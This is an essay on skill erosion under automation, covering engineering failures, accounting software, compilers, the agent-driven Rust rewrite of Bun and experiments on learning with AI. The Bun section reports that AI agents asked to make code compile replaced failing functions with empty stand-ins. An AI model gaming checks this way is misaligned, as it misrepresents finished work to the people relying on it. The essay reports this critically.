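Robertson and Radcliffe (2009), in *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design*, asked whether CAD makes engineers better or worse at finding new and useful ideas. One of them joined a team of six engineers building an experimental rocket engine, part time for 12 months and later full time for eight. Three used an advanced 3D package, while the other three used a basic 2D one and spent much less of their time on it.

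CAD greatly helped the team picture their designs and explain them to each other. But as a model became more detailed, the engineers resisted changing it, even when a change would have solved several problems at once. Robertson and Radcliffe call this premature fixation. Under time pressure, the engineers also sometimes chose whatever was easiest to produce with the software. Those who didn't use the 3D package came up with more ideas, but this comparison is very weak evidence because there were only three people on each side and no measure of creativity.

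To find out whether other designers had the same experience, Robertson and Radcliffe surveyed CAD users, mostly through online forums, and analysed 212 complete responses. About 19% said that the limits of the software, or of their ability to use it, affected their designs. Just over half said they went beyond what the job required because the software was so powerful. When asked what they would do if a better idea came along after they had built a detailed model, only 5% chose the answer that implied premature fixation. Robertson and Radcliffe nevertheless conclude that fixation is "quite widespread". Constant users chose the fixation answer more often than others (7% against 1%), but those percentages represent only about nine people and one person.

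People may be poor judges of their own fixation, since a designer attached to an idea can believe they would drop it. The survey also didn't test what anyone could do without CAD. One respondent feared that modelling so early had "deadened my ability to be a spontaneous thinker", which would be skill decay, but this is a single comment. Most respondents seem to have kept their older methods, and they sketched and talked more when a design was immature.

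Drawing neat lines with a pen is probably an obsolete skill, but rough sketching may still be useful because designers use it to try out ideas before committing to one. Most graduating engineers now prefer CAD models to freehand sketches for communicating their ideas, according to *A Study on the Role of Computer-aided Design in Design Creativity*, so some may never get much practice at sketching.

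### The Hartford Civic Center roof

The arena in Hartford, Connecticut, had a 300-by-360-foot roof, a deep lattice of steel bars that rested on four pylons. The design saved money but departed from standard practice in several ways, so the engineers used computer analysis to verify that it was safe. At 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, the roof collapsed under snow. About 5,000 people had left a basketball game there a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt.

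A long, thin bar under compression tends to fail by buckling, or bowing sideways. The load that buckles it is proportional to 1/*L*², where *L* is its unsupported length, so a brace at the midpoint can make the bar up to four times as strong. The designers assumed that the 30-foot bars in the roof's top layer were braced at their midpoints. But because of the plane the braces lay in, they could stop the bars from bowing in only one direction. In the other direction, the outer bars had no support along their full length.

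The city hired the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates to investigate. According to the firm's report, quoted in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001), the computer model included only the main bars and applied the roof's weight only where those bars met. If the designers had also modelled the smaller bars and the loads between the joints, they would have discovered the instability. In the roof as built, the loads on some outer bars exceeded the bars' capacity by 852%.

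| Hartford roof | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported length of the outer top bars | 15 feet | 30 feet |
| Weight of the frame, per square foot | 18 pounds | 23 pounds |
| Sag before the roof deck went on | The computer's prediction | Twice the prediction |
| Load the roof could carry, per square foot | At least 140 pounds | Collapsed at 66–73 pounds |

The sagging frame should have alerted the engineers to the error. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors reported that parts of it were sagging too much. Once it was up, workers measured twice the predicted sag, and a subcontractor had to alter the supports for the outer panels because they didn't fit. A member of the public later complained that the roof looked unsafe. The engineers replied that theory and reality were bound to differ somewhat. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* notes that the engineers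 had persuaded the city to buy the software by promising it would save half a million dollars, and suggests that doubting its results would have meant doubting the purchase. This explanation of their motives is plausible, but it is a guess.

The same article recommends quick hand calculations to guard against relying too much on software, but they might not have helped here. An engineer who worked out the buckling load by hand but also assumed a 15-foot length would have gotten the same result as the computer. Somebody needed to check the drawings to see what, if anything, stopped the bars from bowing sideways.

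Investigators disagreed about how the roof failed. Loomis, Loomis and Loomis argued that the bars had twisted rather than bowed, while a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld. The design firm disputed the official report. But Loomis agreed with Lev Zetlin Associates that the design had gross errors.

Skill decay is an unlikely explanation, because the designers worked in the early 1970s and had probably trained without such software. They modelled the roof badly and then trusted the model over evidence from the roof itself. The error was also harder to catch because the construction manager refused to pay for a structural engineer to inspect the work, and the city didn't require the independent review it usually demanded for projects of this size.

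### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a base made of 24 hollow concrete cells. Small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, filled with seawater that pressed on the surrounding walls. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into a fjord, deeper than it would sit in service, when a tricell wall gave way. The base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the total loss was about $700 million.

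The designers had used the finite element method, in which software divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the platform's owner, Statoil, found that the designers' model had 23,000 pieces but gave only 53% of the correct shear force where the base failed. Shear force tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigation, blamed an inaccurate approximation of the tricell. The builder's own inquiry reached the same main conclusion, and full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the causes, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

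The designers also overestimated how much shear the wall could bear. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that the building code's formula predicted failure under the pressure of 120 metres of water, but the wall failed at about 65. It needed to withstand 70 metres, or 105 with the usual safety margin. Some of the steel reinforcement stopped just below the point of failure. If it had extended higher, the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more, enough to survive the operation.

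Engineers checked parts of the design by hand, but they relied on the software to identify which parts were critical. The software checked several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads. It underestimated the force at the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it didn't flag them. Formal quality assurance also missed the problem, and Statoil noted that there had been few independent evaluations of the computer's results.

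In *Resonating Cultures* (2004), the sociologist Ger Wackers rejects the usual account, arguing from internal reports and interviews with the engineers that there was "no error". Wackers says the designers followed accepted practice and used sound judgement where the rules left them a choice, and that their work passed several levels of review. Wackers adds that the search for someone to hold liable encouraged investigators to look for a fundamental error. This is a useful warning about hindsight and a reason not to blame the failure on individual carelessness, but a shear force that is out by almost half is still an error, even if everyone followed the procedure that produced it.

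The redesign is better evidence about skill. Fixing the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods their profession had used for the first such platforms 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure by hand and contractors had built most of it. It was ready to go to sea in 1993. The profession had therefore kept the skill, though the original team had not used it where it mattered. This success doesn't show whether engineers who had never designed a platform by hand could have done the same.

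### Approximate hand calculation

Although the platform was complicated, the shear force in a tricell wall is easy to estimate. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an association for engineering simulation, treats the wall as a beam held at both ends, with water pushing evenly along it. The two ends must carry the whole push between them, and by symmetry each carries half. If *p* is the pressure and *L* the length of the wall, the shear force at each end, for every metre of the wall's height, is

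*V* = *pL*/2.

In this simplified version, the wall is 5 metres long. Water pressure rises by about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for every metre of depth, so at 70 metres it is about 700. The total force is 700 × 5 = 3,500 kilonewtons, and each end carries 1,750. A model that gave 53% of the correct value would have given about 930 kilonewtons. An engineer who expected 1,750 would know something was wrong, even if their own estimate could be off by a fifth.

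The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its error is much smaller than the mistake it is meant to catch. A pupil can use 50 × 20 to check 48 × 21 for the same reason. The estimate also helps the engineer understand the computer's output. NAFEMS found that the forces at the corners of the model's pieces gave exactly the right shear, but the stresses inside the pieces could give a figure about 20% out, even when the pieces were very small. An engineer who hadn't worked out the answer by hand might not know which number to trust.

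This calculation might not have saved the platform. NAFEMS considers the hand-calculated forces perfectly adequate for designing the tricell, but the designers would still have needed to judge its strength. According to the code's formula, the wall could withstand 120 metres of water, more than the 105 required, so an engineer with the correct force might have approved it anyway. Statoil's investigators also concluded that the correct force would not have been enough, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. The best reason to think the check would have helped is that the designers, on discovering that the software was wrong by almost half, would probably have re-examined everything else around that joint.

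Researchers can also use rough calculations to check some results. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method has reduced a model's rate of deception from 30% to 27%, based on separate samples of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/200), or 4.6 percentage points, so a three-point drop is weak evidence that the method works. A researcher can work this out without repeating the experiment, but can't tell from the calculation whether the questions measured deception.

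Both failures have led engineers to worry that younger colleagues never develop some basic skills. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) calls for more teaching of basic structural mechanics, and the Engineers Ireland article argues that software training takes time away from first principles. Neither measures whether younger engineers are worse at estimating forces.

### Seven years without doing the sums

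Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) found the case they describe in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* by accident. They were interviewing staff at a Northern European accounting firm about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software used to do for them.

The task was managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose cost a company spreads over several years as depreciation. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts might show €10,000 of depreciation a year for ten years, while tax rules let it deduct €20,000 a year for five. After three years, the totals are €30,000 and €60,000, and somebody has to track the €30,000 difference. This work is slow and complicated when there are many assets and the tax rules change every year, and a mistake that accumulates for several years is hard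 to trace.

In 2008, the firm bought a program that the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst did the calculations, accounted for changes in the law and produced reports that looked like the official tax form. It also suggested answers to questions from the tax office. By all accounts, it did all of this without mistakes.

The accountants gradually stopped following what the program did. It had a feature that explained its calculations, but they rarely used it, and the researchers think that knowing an explanation was available may have made people more comfortable relying on the program. The accountants also stopped keeping up with the rules. One colleague attended outside courses and passed on the lessons, but an accountant called Amy (all the names are pseudonyms) often tuned out. They stopped checking the reports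 too, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant pasted in the program's answer.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. Relying on the program made the work easier, so people paid less attention to it and their skills weakened. The task would then have been harder to do by hand, which gave them more reason to rely on the program. Managers were in a similar circle, because the work was going well and they saw no need to make training compulsory or test what anyone knew.

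In 2015, the firm replaced FAMSyst with a general accounting system to simplify its IT. Its managers didn't realise how much the old program had been doing, and the one colleague who had kept up with the rules soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why figures didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences in depreciation, and Amy said the accountants hadn't known they needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker to find the error and correct the tax reports.

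The accountants then relearned the task by studying old client files, trying to work out FAMSyst's method from its spreadsheets, and attending training that was now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm dropped FAMSyst, their skills were clearly improving.

This is better evidence of lost skill than either engineering failure, but it relies on people's memories, and only four of the 16 people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before or after. The case also mixes two kinds of deskilling. Sue had long experience of the task and seems to have suffered skill decay. Amy and another colleague had joined the department around the time FAMSyst arrived and had never learned the finer points, so much of their difficulty came from unformed skill.

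One could also argue that the skill was obsolete until the managers made it necessary again, since FAMSyst had worked and the trouble began when the firm removed it. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and that complacency had simply caught his team off guard. He may be right that it was worth having, but the accountants were supposed to check its reports, and they could no longer have done so properly if it had made a subtle mistake. This matters more for research agents, because they do make mistakes.

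### Plausible results and late discovery

A pilot who flies badly by hand usually finds out within seconds, but design errors and lost accounting skills can go unnoticed for years. The Hartford roof stood for five years, the Sleipner base took about three years to design and build, and the accountants relied on FAMSyst for seven. Alignment research is closer to these cases than to flying. Its experiments can take days or weeks, the systems it studies are too complex to understand by inspection, and a wrong result can look like a right one. If a faulty test makes a model appear honest, other researchers may build on that result for months before anyone notices.

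The delay gives people time to check, but that helps little if nothing prompts them to do so. Hartford's engineers had years to act on the sag, and a few days spent re-examining their assumptions might have saved the roof.

Late discovery also deprives people of feedback. Before FAMSyst, the accountants' reports often contained errors or unclear items, and the accountants routinely dealt with questions from the tax office. The program nearly ended those questions, which saved everyone time but probably also took away the accountants' most regular reminder of how the rules worked.

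## Why did programmers lose low-level skills with little harm?

In the early 1950s, almost all programmers wrote the instructions that a computer's processor carries out. Few can do so now, because programs called compilers translate code written in a programming language into those instructions. Hardly anyone considers this a problem. The reliability of compilers can't be the whole explanation, because the accountants' software also did its calculations correctly, and they still suffered from losing the skill.

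### One line of code and its translation

A processor runs machine code, which consists entirely of numbers. Assembly language gives those numbers readable names, usually with one line for each instruction. Someone who writes in a higher-level language such as C doesn't need to write either. Lecture slides from Northwestern University (2011) follow one line of C through its translation.

| Language | The same step |
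|---|---|
| C | `int t = x+y;` |
| Assembly language | `addl 8(%ebp),%eax` |
| Machine code | `03 45 08` |

The C line adds two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, and calls the result *t*. In the assembly code, *x* is already in `%eax`, a register, which is one of a few small storage slots inside the processor. *y* is in main memory, 8 bytes past an address held in another register, `%ebp`. The instruction adds *y* to *x* and leaves the sum in `%eax`. In the machine code, 03 means "add", 45 identifies the two registers, and 08 is the distance of 8 bytes.

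An assembly programmer has to choose registers and keep track of which values each instruction overwrites. A compiler does both. Wies warns students in *Machine Level* that a different compiler version, different settings or a different processor can produce very different assembly code. C programmers can usually ignore these differences because the rules of C specify what a program must do and leave the choice of instructions open.

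### What FORTRAN had to prove

FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, was the first such language to win over large numbers of working programmers. John Backus, who led the project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that programmers in 1954 were convinced that nobody could automate efficient programming. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Their promoters had also advertised "almost human abilities" to understand what users needed, but the systems turned out to be clumsy.

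IBM's new computer, the 704, made it harder for translated code to compete with handwritten code. Older machines had no built-in way to calculate with fractions, so programs spent most of their time on that, and other inefficiencies were hardly noticeable. The 704 did these calculations about ten times faster, which made any waste in the translated code easier to notice. Backus's team believed customers might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so they treated the language as the easy part and spent most of their effort on the compiler. They kept telling customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, but it took more than two years.

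Computer centres had a strong financial reason to want programming automated. Their programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the total cost.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a 47-statement FORTRAN program in four hours. The IBM 704 computer took six minutes to translate it into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found the faulty FORTRAN statement from the output alone, without examining the computer's memory. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days and that the program would have run hardly any faster.

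This is one example, chosen by the people who built the system, so their customers' behaviour is better evidence. In April 1958, a survey of 26 computer centres with a 704 found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. These programmers could still write assembly code and read the compiler's output, which often surprised them with its quality, so they could judge well whether they were giving anything up. Later programmers mostly had to trust that judgement.

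### From assembly code to memory management

Programmers gradually stopped writing assembly routinely. Haldar, in *LLMs are compilers*, says the skill became irrelevant once compilers produced fast code and improvements in processors outweighed the small remaining difference in speed. Specialists still write some assembly, but an ordinary programmer can have a long career without it.

Many programmers have also lost, or never learned, manual memory management. In C, the programmer has to write code to reserve memory for a program's data and release it afterwards. If they forget to release it, the program uses more and more memory. If they release the same memory twice, or use it after releasing it, the program may crash or corrupt its data. Languages such as Python and JavaScript automatically release memory that a program no longer needs, so programmers who have only used those languages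 have never formed the skill.

It's hard to regret losing the skill of managing memory by hand, because even careful experts make many mistakes at it. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. His team ran a memory-error detector on every change and tested Bun around the clock with automatically generated inputs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) nevertheless lists a series of crashes and leaks that they had to fix in a single release. Another bug leaked about 3 megabytes every time Bun packaged a project. After 2,000 rounds in one test, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and a corrected one 609. Sumner doesn't blame Zig, because Bun mixes manual and automatic memory management, which is unusually difficult.

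The evidence that these losses were mostly harmless comes from decades of working software, not from tests of what programmers can do unaided, like the ones pilots took. Faster processors also helped by hiding inefficiencies that would have mattered in 1957.

### Why people can rely on a compiler

A programming language has exact rules. The first FORTRAN manual set out the language's rules in only 51 pages, including a formal definition of what counts as an expression. If a programmer breaks the rules, the compiler will usually reject the program instead of guessing what they meant. A programmer can therefore know what a line of code should do without knowing which machine instructions will do it.

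Compilers also give the same result each time they compile the same code. The software author Martin Fowler, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, says he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs. If a program misbehaves, the programmer can therefore change one line, recompile and be fairly sure that any difference came from that line. If the compiler is at fault, its maintainers can reproduce the error.

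Those maintainers learn about errors from many users. In 1957, FORTRAN's customers reported bugs by telegram, letter and telephone. A coordinator passed each report to whoever had written that part of the compiler, then sent the correction to every computer centre, so one customer's report could spare the others the same bug. Customers didn't need to understand the compiler, as long as a few specialists did.

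Programmers also never have to take over from a compiler the way pilots must when an autopilot disconnects. When a compiler rejects a program, the program hasn't started running, so the programmer can rewrite the line or wait for a fix.

### When the details matter after all

A compiler is an abstraction layer, a tool that lets people work without knowing the details beneath it. Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) argues that such tools never hide the details completely. It gives the example of a program that adds up the numbers in a large table. Suppose the table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and the computer stores it row by row. Reading along a row takes neighbouring numbers from memory, but reading down a column skips 10,000 places each time. Computers fetch memory in blocks, so reading by column can take far longer to produce the same total,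 and a programmer who knows nothing about memory won't know why.

Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning." His examples don't quite support this. In most of them, something visibly fails or runs slowly, and the explanation lies only a layer or two down. Someone with a slow database query needs to know how the database searches, but not how the processor adds. Cook (2009), in *Leaky abstractions and hockey stick learning curves*, more sensibly suggests learning the layers below until they stop leaking. One of Spolsky's examples is more worrying because nobody sees an error. If a file server fails at the wrong moment, a mail system may not find a user's forwarding instructions, so it doesn't forward the message, and the user may never know it was missing.

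Ignoring the details can also make programs much slower. In 2020, Charles Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two tables of numbers, each 4,096 by 4,096. A simple Python program took about seven hours. The same method in C was 47 times faster, and a version tuned to the processor took less than half a second, more than 60,000 times faster than the Python program. But not every programmer needs to know how to do this tuning, because specialists put fast routines into shared libraries, and a Python programmer who calls one gets most of the benefit.

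Compilers make mistakes too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into wrong code. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson report that a later version of Csmith found seven more silent errors in recent compilers.

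This is an exception to the idea that programmers can trust their compilers, but a fairly small one. Random programs contain strange combinations that people rarely write, so the count doesn't show how often ordinary software is affected. More assembly skill among ordinary programmers would have helped little, because few would have thought to read the compiler's translation of code that looked correct. Automated testing by specialists was a better remedy, and it works because C has exact rules. A tester can give the same program to several compilers, and if the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

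Sabotage is harder to deal with than accidental errors. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" how someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly added a back door to other programs. The altered compiler would also add the alteration to new versions of itself, so a person reading the compiler's source code would find nothing wrong. Having many users protects well against accidental errors, which sooner or later inconvenience somebody, but much less well against an error designed to stay hidden.

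### Are coding agents the next layer?

Many developers think AI will soon do to programming languages what compilers did to assembly. Haldar describes a language model as a compiler that translates English into a high-level language. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the software security company Trail of Bits, reports that several people building with AI made the same comparison. They expected developers to stop looking at code altogether and instead specify what they wanted and test whether they had got it. On this view, anyone who insists on reading code written by an AI agent resembles the assembly programmers who resisted C.

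Trail of Bits replies that compilers are deterministic, so the same input gives the same output, while language models are not. Fowler agrees, although he thinks the move to programming with language models is as fundamental as the move from assembly to high-level languages. He can't save his prompts and expect them to produce the same program next time.

Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, answers that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. He is right, and Spolsky's article contains a good example. The internet's basic method of sending data can lose pieces or deliver them in the wrong order. A second layer, called TCP, checks each piece on arrival and has any missing or damaged ones sent again. But TCP relies on a quick, exact test of whether a piece arrived intact. An agent can be made equally dependable only if someone has such a test for its code.

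Variation between runs may also matter less than the critics suggest, because an agent's output is ordinary code that will compile the same way every time once a team has saved it. The ambiguity of English is a bigger problem. Suppose someone asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from a list. Two customers can share a name, and one customer can have two email addresses, so a programmer writing the code by hand has to choose a rule for what counts as a duplicate. An agent may ask which rule to use, but it may also pick one itself, and the program will run without an error even if it deletes different customers who share a name.

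A test would catch this if it included two customers with the same name, but whoever writes the test has to think of that. If the agent also writes the tests, it may misread the request the same way twice. The person could instead write a request that leaves no room for misreading, but for a large program that would be close to writing code. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* argues that programmers have nearly always needed a "repository of determinism", a place where they can see exactly what the computer will do. For most programmers, that place is now the source code. Today's models interpret requests far better than the systems that promoters oversold in the 1950s, but FORTRAN succeeded because it gave people an exact way to state what they needed, so it didn't have to interpret their requests.

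### The rewriting of Bun

In May 2026, Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun from Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product.)

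Software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), argued that "Rust is expendable" because Bun's team had shown that they could move to almost any language in a week or two. If so, most programmers may be losing the need for expertise in a particular language, as they did with assembly.

However, the translation was unusually easy to check. Bun already had a large set of tests, written in a language that Bun itself runs, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. On one operating system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents' code had to pass them all, and nobody removed or skipped any. Where the tests had gaps, the old code showed what the new code should do, so nobody had to decide what Bun was for or turn vague goals into exact requirements. The Rust compiler also caught errors, and at one stage the agents worked through about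 16,000 of them.

Even so, the rewrite broke at least 19 things. In one case, the Zig code had put a necessary step inside a check for programming errors. Rust leaves this type of check out of the finished product, so the step was lost there, although everything still worked in the version developers use for testing. In another, the agents left in a temporary number that cut the limit on long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The new code had passed Bun's entire test suite before Sumner accepted it, so the tests must have missed these cases. The team has since fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

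Sumner still read the code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the process on three files before starting on the other 1,445. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents and read their output, and he compared much of the old and new code side by side. When he asked the agents to make everything compile, they replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, so he changed their instructions to stop this. He also made sure that the tests were actually running. Willison's description of the project as "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" would not fit someone using a compiler.

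Other copies of Claude did much of the detailed reviewing. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the agent that had made them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. Many programmers could no longer spot this kind of low-level mistake. An ordinary programmer may not need the skill if an AI reviewer has it, but somebody still has to find out how much the reviewer misses. Sumner was well placed to do this because he had written the first version of Bun by hand, just as the first operators of Bainbridge's automated plants had previously done the work manually.

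The result seems to work. Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code, its coding agent, since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. The project is strong evidence that people can leave the translation of a well-tested program to an agent, but much weaker evidence that they can stop reading code when an agent builds something new.

### When is the loss of a lower-level skill harmless?

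Compilers suggest several conditions, and each has failed in at least one other case.

| Condition | How compilers meet it | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| People can state exactly what they want | Programming languages have fixed rules | An agent told to "remove duplicates" |
| The tool is nearly always right, or people can check it without the lost skill | Compilers rarely mistranslate ordinary code | The model of the Sleipner platform |
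| Errors come to light before they do much damage | Many people use the same compiler and report its bugs | The Hartford roof |
| Some people keep the skill and can help | Specialists maintain compilers | The Marshall pipeline, where supervisors shared the controllers' mistake |
| Nobody has to take over suddenly | A failed translation can wait | Air France 447 |
| The tool remains available | Programmers can keep using a compiler for decades | The accounting firm that dropped FAMSyst |

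A tool doesn't have to meet every condition equally well. One that often makes mistakes can still be safe if checking its output is easy and exact, as it is with TCP. If people can neither say exactly what they want nor check what they got, they can't tell how reliable the tool is, and its record may look good only because nobody has noticed its errors.

The condition that errors come to light is especially hard for agents to meet. Everyone who uses a compiler relies on the same translation rules, so a bug that one person reports may well be one that thousands of others would have encountered. An agent writes new code for each request, so if it misunderstands one person, others are unlikely to discover the mistake, even though millions may use the same model. Bun's errors surfaced partly because many people were running the same finished program, whereas a script that an agent writes for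 one person to use once doesn't get that scrutiny.

Most programmers could safely forget assembly because compiler engineers still knew it. A profession may need some specialists to keep a skill that almost all its other members can do without. When people decide separately to give up such a skill, each may be right only as long as enough others keep it.

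## What do experiments show about learning with AI assistants?

A profession can keep specialists in a skill only if some newcomers learn it, and newcomers to programming and research now learn with AI assistants. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this helps or harms them. AI seems to do the most harm when it does the task that people later have to do alone. But almost all of these experiments were on people still learning a skill, so they are weak evidence about whether experienced researchers lose skills they already have.

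### A new programming library

The experiment closest to an alignment researcher's work involved 52 software developers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked them to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer every second while other functions run. Everyone had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. A randomly chosen half also had a chatbot that could see their code and write a complete solution. All the developers then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it and finding bugs.

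The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. This is a gap of 17 percentage points, though people often quote it as a 17% fall. The paper itself gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, which would put the average developer without AI ahead of about 77% of those with it. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

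AI didn't clearly save time either. Developers with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some developers with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. But four developers without AI ran out of time, and none with AI did, so the averages probably understate how much time AI saved.

The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a result. A developer who has to fix that mistake alone learns how Trio handles waiting, which was on the quiz. This plausibly explains why the gap was widest on debugging, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question.

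More than half of the developers had been programming for at least seven years. The group with AI scored lower at every level of experience, so programming experience doesn't seem to guarantee that someone will learn a new tool while AI is using it for them.

### Practising with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had either a chatbot much like ChatGPT or a tutor based on the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers.

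| Pupils practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Both figures are relative changes, so this 17% isn't comparable with the 17% from the programming experiment. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but pupils who had used it did no better on the exam than those who had only books.

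The chatbot also got only 51% of the practice problems right. Its mistakes don't seem to explain most of the harm, however. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, found no clear sign that pupils did especially badly on an exam problem when the chatbot tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues think pupils mostly relied on the chatbot instead of working through the problems themselves. The tutor gave hints, but it also had correct solutions and notes on common mistakes supplied by teachers, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the hints.

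*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that already had the answers. They then lost access to it without warning and had to solve three more problems alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without ever having AI | Difference in standard deviations |
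|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with better controls | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The effect measured in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, because weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment used a pretest instead, and the effect was less than half as large.

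Adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen similar problems, so they were better warmed up. Those who had used AI may also have been less willing to try. In the first fractions experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for people without AI, and in the reading experiment they skipped 8%, compared with 1%. Participants weren't paid more for right answers, whereas a researcher whose results depend on finding a bug has a much stronger reason to persist. The tests also came immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

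*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found weak evidence of a similar pattern in logic puzzles. In the study, 124 adults used clues to work out the order of six objects. During the middle part, some could press a button to reveal where one object belonged, for a small points penalty. This "AI" was simulated and always right. From the first part to the last, people without the button improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, while those with the smallest penalty for using it improved by 1.32. The difference was significant only at p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could reasonably be due to chance. The groups were equally accurate at the end, although the smallest-penalty group took longer on each puzzle.

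### When AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 students at an American college 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the rooms could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and those in the other half could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without help. They hadn't known about either in advance.

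On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI raised this by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The later gain was 54% of the first in percentage points but 75% in standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out. The later gain is less certain (p = 0.068).

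Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain on the first test, where students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules. The gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations when they leave out everyone who admitted cheating. But nobody broke the rules a week later, when students who had been allowed AI still wrote somewhat better essays.

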